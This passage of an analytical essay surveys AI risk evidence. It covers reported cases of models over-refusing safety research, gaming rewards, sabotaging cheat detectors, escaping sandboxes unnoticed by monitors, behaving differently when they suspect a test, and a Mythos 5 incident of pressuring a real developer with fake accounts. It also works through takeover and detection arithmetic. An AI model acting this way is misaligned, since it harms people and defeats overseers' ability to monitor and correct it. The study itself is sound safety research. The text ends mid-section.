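An AI model also found a serious weakness in the mathematical design of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had been examining for two years. Digital signature schemes let a computer verify that a message comes from its supposed sender, and HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to remain secure against quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster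 attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, so its users would need keys twice as long for the same security. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery endangered no one. Leiden University helped develop HAWK, and its *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treats the discovery as a sign of AI's promise as well as of the difficulty of keeping digital security ahead of new threats.

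Several copies of Mythos worked together to find the attack, which shows how a group can succeed even when its members are unreliable. One copy considered the crucial idea and wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

A related result shows that a model may need little help to overcome its weaknesses. Anthropic also asked Mythos to improve the best attacks on shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. At first the model responded that this was impossible and looked only for easy results. The physics agents were also weak at choosing what to work on, but here a researcher overcame the problem with a handful of short messages telling the model to look for something worth publishing.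 Mythos eventually sped up the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far too slow to use.

The HAWK attack is much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack can't be run in practice, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident of an idea that the model had found in a week. For a criminal who relied on AI for cryptography, the model's unreliability would hardly matter when an attack could be tested immediately, but it would matter a great deal when only an expert could assess the attack.

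### Biological weapons

Biology is Transformer's leading example, but the article supports it with arguments, without any measurements. The success of Astra and Mythos at hacking doesn't supply the missing evidence, because if ability is as uneven as safety researchers say, a model's skill at hacking is weak evidence about its skill at virology.

The conditions that make repeated attempts useful also hold less well here. A failed experiment uses up time and materials, may injure the person doing it, and gives suppliers or neighbours a chance to notice. A successful experiment is also harder to recognize than a successful login. A model that is right 30% of the time would waste much of a would-be attacker's effort, and a person without training could not tell which answers were right.

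The argument that a person can supply the missing skills is stronger. Astra's very low score on microscopy and pathology images would hardly hold back a trained microbiologist, who can read their own slides. Someone with a laboratory can also do the physical work that general-purpose AI still does badly. So Transformer's scenario of a malicious *expert* is more plausible than one in which a chatbot turns a beginner into a weapon maker, though far fewer people have the expertise.

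A proper test of the danger would compare how far people get with a model to how far similar people get with only textbooks and a search engine. A high score on a biology exam can't show that difference, just as a bar exam can't show how a model would handle a client. Even a small increase in the probability of the worst biological outcomes would matter, because they could kill very large numbers of people, but showing that a model causes such an increase requires separate evidence.

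### The objection that clumsy systems would fail

Critics of takeover scenarios can accept everything so far about hacking and still argue that takeover, in which an AI system or a group of them gains lasting control over humanity, is a different kind of task. A system would have to escape its developer's control, acquire money and computers, conceal its actions, get people or machines to act for it in the physical world, and then hold out against governments that could cut its power or go to war. If the plan has twenty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan has a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰), like the assistant that has to serve twenty customers in a row without a mistake. At 90% per step, the chance drops to 12%.

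The critics also expect the chance of success at each step to be low. Training removes errors that interfere with a system's normal work, but nobody trains a model on practice takeovers, so its worst blind spots are likely to be in the parts of a takeover that resemble no ordinary job. Other steps depend on facts that reasoning alone can't supply, such as how a new machine will behave once built or how a particular general will react to a threat. The system would have to learn these by trial and error, which takes time and leaves traces.

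Early failures would then make later attempts harder. If a clumsy system tried to seize power and failed, companies and governments would have a strong reason to improve security, restrict dangerous designs and pay for more safety research. Competition between AI systems might make such failures happen sooner, because a system that expects a stronger rival with different goals to arrive next year has a reason to act before it is ready. On this view, people will see many bungled attempts before a competent one, and their defences may improve faster than the systems do.

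People who worry about takeover have several answers. One is that a plan can survive a mistake. If a system can notice that a step has failed and try it once more, a step that works 95% of the time now works 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 36% to about 95%. But this depends on noticing the failure, and agents in both the Princeton tests and the physics projects were poor at recognizing their own failures. That evidence favours the critics, at least for open-ended work. Hacking is easier in this respect, because the network shows whether an attempt has worked.

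Companies also train AI in skills that would be useful for seizing power, because customers want systems that can plan strategy, persuade people, find security flaws, develop new technology and run large organizations. A system good enough to manage a multinational company would have many of the skills on the critics' list, even if nobody had trained it for a takeover.

Automating AI research might supply some of the other capabilities, and even partial automation could matter. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in AI research a hundred times faster, while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8 times faster. The human part prevents a hundredfold speedup, but almost five years of progress in one year would leave much less time to learn from early failures.

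AI systems may be visibly clumsy for only a short time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never got through Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got through in every completed run. The institute had spent five months building the test and expected it to last much longer. This is one test of one skill, so it doesn't show that planning or deception would improve as suddenly, but it weakens the assumption that a system has to go through a long stage of partial success that gives people warning.

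Finally, a warning helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which was a warning of sorts, and more powerful models followed within months. The critics assume a reasonably competent response, while many safety researchers expect competing companies to patch the immediate problem and carry on. If those researchers are right, even a moderately capable system could do great harm after people had noticed the danger.

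### How much detection matters

A small extension of the arithmetic shows when getting caught makes a difference. Suppose that an attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to detection with probability *d*, which ends the campaign. If *S* is the chance of eventual success, then

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

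because the attacker either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back where it started. Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

An attacker with a 5% success rate will eventually succeed about 84% of the time if only one failure in a hundred leads to detection, but only about 10% of the time if half of them do:

| Success rate per attempt | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
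|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The table supports the critics when the system is unreliable and people are watching closely, but their objection weakens as the success rate rises. If a system fails only one time in ten, catching it after a failure does little good. Defenders then have to stop attacks while they are under way, which lowers *p* itself. The absence of defenders in Zero Energy therefore matters a great deal, because the test does not show how much a competent security team would have reduced Astra's success rate.

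Detection also means different things for different harms. A company that notices a criminal's failed attack can block it, but the criminal is free to attack the next company, often from another country. The campaign ends only if the police make an arrest or the criminal loses access to the model, so *d* is small. Cybercrime meets the conditions of the safety argument almost perfectly, because there are thousands of possible targets, failed attacks have little consequence for the criminal, and feedback is immediate. Other forms of misuse meet them to the extent that a person can judge the model's answers and do the rest of the work.

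An AI system acting against its developer is in a much weaker position. The developer can record everything the system does and may need only one discovery to shut down or retrain every copy, so *d* could be high. *d* is low only if the system is good at hiding, nobody reads the records, or the developer sees the problem and keeps the system running. The system also has to keep control after gaining it, so a single success isn't enough. Harm of this kind therefore requires either a system with few weaknesses along its whole route to power or people who repeatedly fail to respond.

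Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. That may concede slightly too much, because a system would need only the skills for one workable route to power, not every human skill. Astra's hacking results are evidence about one part of such a route, but they are much weaker evidence about long-term concealment, judgment and recovery from unfamiliar mistakes. An AI takeover also requires a system that pursues goals its developers don't share, whereas a criminal who misuses a model already has a motive.

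## The safety reading: values that fail outside training

Training can produce a system whose skills carry over to new situations but whose good behaviour does not, even if the developer never meant to give it bad goals. Safety researchers worry about this value brittleness because the system stays competent while it does the wrong thing.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In capability misgeneralization, the system becomes incompetent, like a delivery robot that gets stuck in snow. In goal misgeneralization, it remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, like a robot that crosses the snow easily and leaves the parcel at the wrong house. The drop in accuracy when someone rewords an ordinary task is mostly capability misgeneralization.

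The two failures need different remedies. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of each action and then scoring them. Better predictions will make it less clumsy, but if the scoring is wrong, they will also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. Improvements that normally make a system more robust can therefore make goal misgeneralization worse, so safety researchers don't expect more reliable models to solve this problem automatically.

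Good behaviour can fail because a system learned the wrong goal, because later training changed far more than its trainers intended, or because rewording a request gets past a refusal. Researchers have studied these mechanisms separately, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play it. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

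The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the goal the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end.

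Success rates alone can hide this distinction. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found it collected the moved coin about 59% of the time. A baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time, and the paper suggests the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might have thought the agent was pursuing the coin but often failed to reach it.

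More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer the more often they moved the coin during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, and the agent learned to find them anywhere in a level. The 2023 paper's agent needed no varied training. It kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind.

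CoinRun is therefore solved as a technical challenge, but the solution depended on someone knowing what to vary. The designers could see that the coin was always at the right-hand end, whereas nobody can list everything that coincides with good behaviour in the training of a large language model. Being checked is probably one of those things. If a model behaves well throughout training and testing, researchers can't tell from its scores whether it learned to behave well in general or only when people are likely to be watching.

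Extending this explanation from a video game to language models is still partly conjecture. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* repeats a suggestion that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answered questions about how to commit crimes because it had learned to give competent answers on any topic. The paper calls this speculative. The human raters who scored the model's answers might have rewarded the wrong thing, in which case the model would have learned what they taught it.

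### Narrow training, broad effects

The evidence from language models is more direct for emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw.

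They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned model said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. On a broader set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the well-known 20% figure comes from the questions that brought out the effect best.

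*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes their controls, which help identify the cause. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. It also mattered that the assistant was apparently deceiving someone who had asked for help. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase was present. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found a well-behaved model.

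A common explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. The model may fit the new examples more easily by becoming more like a malicious character in general than by learning only to sabotage code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a version of this explanation.

Bad behaviour can also spread without anyone choosing malicious examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in about 12% of one set of tests it also tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting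 largely stopped the behaviour from spreading, much as the educational framing had for Betley and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites two studies that show the limits of such instructions. In one, models trained this way could still be led into the unwanted behaviour. In the other, conducted in different settings, the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

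### What later replications found

The effect is less widespread than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Larger models tended to show it more severely, with a correlation of 0.67. If that relationship holds, the effect would worsen as models get larger, but 12 models are a small sample for estimating it.

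Other results make a simple size threshold unlikely. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by training them on examples such as bad medical advice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found it in all four of their models with each of three sets of harmful examples. The original training of one model included extra text about well-behaved AI. That model misbehaved much less before it was trained on the harmful examples, but the extra text did not protect it against their effect. The choice of harmful examples probably explains some of the disagreement with Schreiber and Goldstein.

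Schreiber and Goldstein also found that their models usually mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Customers who fine-tune a company's closed model often can't stop training partway, but making smaller adjustments at each training step removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

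*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is itself rather brittle. The lengths of the answers in the training data explained most of the rapid recovery in its first experiments, where a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour.

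This result is evidence against the idea that a few thousand examples give a model a lasting evil character, but it offers little reassurance to companies that fine-tune models. If something as superficial as answer length can affect how a model behaves, nobody can predict the effect of a set of examples just by reading them.

Some remedies also make the remaining misbehaviour harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three methods used in production. All three reduced misbehaviour, but some of what remained now appeared only in particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts. A test that omitted those contexts would understate the misbehaviour.

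### Refusals that depend on wording

A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone asks differently. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general method, one that gets around a model's safety rules across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

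The trend since then has been similar. GPT-6 Astra refused OpenAI's trick requests at a higher rate, although about one in ten still got through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reported no evidence of what it would class as a critical way around the safeguards.

These results describe a whole product, so they are poor evidence about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable has separate programs, called classifiers, that look for high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A company can make a product much harder to misuse this way without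 changing the model's trained values. Blocking users' requests for dangerous help is also little evidence of what the model would do on its own initiative.

Models can also refuse work they should help with. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, which is evidence against the more pessimistic expectations about such models. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research.

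Unlike the CoinRun failure, wording-dependent refusals usually involve an opponent who searches for wording that gets past the refusal. The CoinRun agent went wrong without anyone trying to mislead it, and so did Betley and colleagues' models once they had been trained.

### Yudkowsky's "value is fragile"

In the well-known 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argued that human values have many parts and that leaving out just one could ruin the future. In his example, a powerful civilization with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever, which people today would see as an enormous waste. Despite the similar wording, this is a different claim from saying that values are brittle.

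Yudkowsky's thesis is about which values a powerful system has, whereas value brittleness is about whether a system keeps to its values when circumstances change. The civilization without boredom could pursue the same incomplete values in every situation and under any pressure. A model could also understand human values very well and drop them as soon as someone reworded a request. Neither increasingly robust refusals nor a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin is evidence for or against Yudkowsky's thesis.

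Language models have changed the debate about the thesis. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 can already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people. He took this to suggest that conveying the full range of human values to a machine is easier than writers like Yudkowsky had implied. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable system to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them.

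An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between the two.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly as well aligned as its own best-behaved models and better aligned than other companies' models. The company also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicated it was aware those actions were unacceptable.

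The following month, the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

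Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. In its written reasoning, the model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The model could give the right answer, but that knowledge didn't govern what it did during the task. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

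Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after such incidents. In November it released Mythos 5.2 and kept the rating at "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, the model most closely related to Mythos 5.2, was 3.3%, so most of the improvement had already happened by the time Opus 5.5 came out.

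The AI Security Institute got results that look much worse on a related question. It told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

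The two results are compatible, because Anthropic measured how often the model leaves a sandbox unprompted and the institute measured how well it can do so when asked. Mythos 5.2 appears to break out unprompted less often than Mythos 5 and to be better at breaking out than older models. A model can therefore behave better on average and still pose a greater risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

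### When a model suspects a test

The low rate of sandbox-breaking is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit used tools that examine a model's internal workings. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

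| What the test measured | Mythos 5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| Escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed when told to try | 45% of attempts | Earlier models: under 15% |
| Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases | – |
| Let awareness of a test shape a substantive choice | 43% of transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

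A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *r*ₛ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r*ₙ its rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is

*m* = *a* *r*ₛ + (1 − *a*) *r*ₙ

In real use, where the model has less reason for suspicion, *r*ₙ is the more relevant rate. The worst case is that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so that *r*ₛ is zero and all the observed misbehaviour comes from the remaining runs. Then

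*r*ₙ = *m* / (1 − *a*)

If the observed rate is 3.1% and the model suspects a test in 43% of runs, *r*ₙ can be at most 5.4%. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, *r*ₙ could be as high as 77.5%. These limits aren't estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests with different definitions of awareness. But when a model suspects a test in nearly every run, even a good observed result provides little information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

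A model can also consider whether it is being tested without behaving better because of it. A conscientious employee might wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and still handle it as they would a real one. Similarly, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude can point out that it may be in a test but should act as if the consequences could be real.

Suspicion of a test could also make harmful behaviour more likely, as it seems to have done for Mythos 5, which attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. If Mythos 5.2 were similar, tests would exaggerate how badly it behaves in ordinary use. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how often test awareness occurs but offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models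 did better in recreations of the July incident because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

One way to find out would be to run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and see whether the model behaves differently when it has less reason to suspect a test. Developers can also watch what models do in real use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that this is getting harder too. Monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. In its sandbox tests, monitors caught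 almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### Does a text generator have values?

Someone who shares Bender's view that language models only manipulate linguistic form can object to the safety reading because, on that view, the models have no values that could be brittle. The sentence "AI should enslave humans" would then be evidence only about the text the model learned from.

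The safety argument doesn't require models to want anything, however. A developer whose model sends malicious code to a stranger has the same problem whether or not the model intended it. The CoinRun agent is a small network that presumably wants nothing, yet we can predict what it will do when someone moves the coin if we describe its goal as reaching the right-hand end rather than reaching the coin. Researchers can use "goal" and "value" in this sense, to mean a short description of behaviour that stays accurate in new situations.

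The objection is stronger against taking a model's words at face value. Mythos 5's written reasons for treating its targets as simulated were invalid, so they may be a poor guide to what produced its behaviour. Talking about a model's values can also distract from people's decisions. In the July incident, for example, people had enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards.

Even in the thin sense, a model might have no stable values to describe. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that measure models' political opinions with multiple-choice questionnaires. They found that models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely, and that answers also changed depending on exactly how the researchers forced a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025)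 found similar instability across question formats when they tested whose cultural values models reflect.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They then checked whether a single scale of value could account for all the choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

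*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as *x* pulls ahead.

The scale fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest, the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. The models had some preferences that nobody would have chosen to train, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of others.

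Both sets of findings can be true, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same form, and rank them differently when the form changes or when it can decline to choose. Consistency within one format is evidence of structure, since random answers would produce many more cycles. But it doesn't show that the structure would hold in other formats, as a claim about stable values requires. Answers about hypothetical outcomes don't necessarily predict actions either. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged the harm of an attack in one context and carried it out in another. All three preference studies also predate the models of 2026 by at least a year.

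More coherent preferences wouldn't necessarily be better. A system that consistently ranks lives by nationality is easier to predict than one that answers at random, but it also applies the same prejudice every time.

### Whose values?

Many AI ethics scholars would ask whose values a company is trying to stabilize before asking how stable they are. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the first question is hard to avoid even for an agent in a maze. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the agent's behaviour can't show which they cared about.

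The company that develops a commercial language model decides what counts as a failure. Its staff choose which requests the model should refuse, how it should handle disputed moral questions, and when it should put a customer's wishes above other people's interests. The people affected by those choices usually have no say in them. A perfectly stable model would apply the company's choices, including any mistakes and prejudices in them, in every conversation.

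Safety researchers can answer that almost any set of values needs some stability. A hospital, a trade union and an elected government may want different things from an AI system, but none of them can get what they want from a system whose behavior changes when someone adds a few thousand training examples. Hardly anyone thinks a test should involve attacking a stranger, so the July incident didn't depend on a subtle disagreement about values.

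That answer works for harms that nearly everyone rejects, but it is weaker for contested cases. Making a model more faithful to its owner's intentions reduces the danger that it will act against them, but also makes it more useful to an owner with bad intentions. Which of the two questions comes first therefore depends on the decision being made. An engineer can test whether a model will leave its sandbox without first settling whose morality it should follow, but a government that wants to require "aligned" models has to specify whom they should be aligned with.

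## Whether AI failures are random or systematic

In the July exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. The model may be erratic and occasionally go wrong, or it may have a consistent aim that leads to harm only in some runs. Both AI ethics and AI safety researchers have reason to care which explanation is right.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare random failures to industrial accidents. Their example, on Anthropic's research blog, is a model that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Repeated failure in one direction looks more like a wrong goal. Such a model might run the reactor above its safe limit every night because its training rewarded output. A second copy could take over from the distracted model, but it would probably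 make the same choice as the model with the wrong goal.

Whether errors are random or systematic determines whether trying again helps the people who depend on a system's decisions. Suppose software wrongly rejects 5% of valid benefit claims. If the errors are random, rerunning the rejected claims approves 95% of the valid ones, leaving 0.25% of all valid claims rejected. If the software makes the same mistake about the same people every time, reapplying doesn't help them. Idaho's benefits formula made errors of this second kind, because a formula gives the same person the same result every time.

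Safety researchers worry about systematic errors because companies run many copies of a model at once. If a thousand copies share the same wrong goal, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling out as random errors would.

### Splitting the error in two

The idea began with a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain. He thought that fears of an AI takeover rested on the untested assumption that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal more consistently than any person. People are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour less coherent.

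To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew to help with a survey. Some listed 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained each entry's behaviour. The more intelligent the first group judged an entry to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the six people who judged coherence disagreed widely. He also acknowledged that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

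The 2026 paper, which he co-wrote, replaces opinions with measurements. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. "Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice. If *x* is the result of a run, *x̄* the average result and *y* the right one, the simplest version of the split is

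average of (*x* − *y*)² = (*x̄* − *y*)² + average of (*x* − *x̄*)²

or, in words, error = bias² + variance. The paper's main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

For a whole test, the researchers divide the total variance across all questions by the total error. A score of 0 means that every error repeats exactly, and a score of 1 means that all the error comes from variation. Unlike the Princeton group's consistency scores, which only compare runs with one another, this measure also requires a correct answer.

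Three invented models show how the score behaves:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Model B makes a quarter of Model A's error but is eight times as incoherent. Model C has less bias and less variance than Model A, and it still scores 0.8. The score describes what kind of error remains, so a model can have a high score and very little error.

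### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 real software problems (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

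The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general-knowledge tests, it ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on those tests therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes were almost equally incoherent at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate. In an extreme case the researchers chose as an illustration, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every run between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected.

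The results on model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, but that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

In a toy experiment that gave a clearer result, the researchers trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As model size increased, the models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

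That conclusion depends on treating bias as a sign of a wrong objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that the small models got stuck because they weren't good enough at the task, not because they were pursuing a different objective. Bias that comes from a lack of ability is poor evidence about what a highly capable system would aim for.

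### Is longer reasoning the cause?

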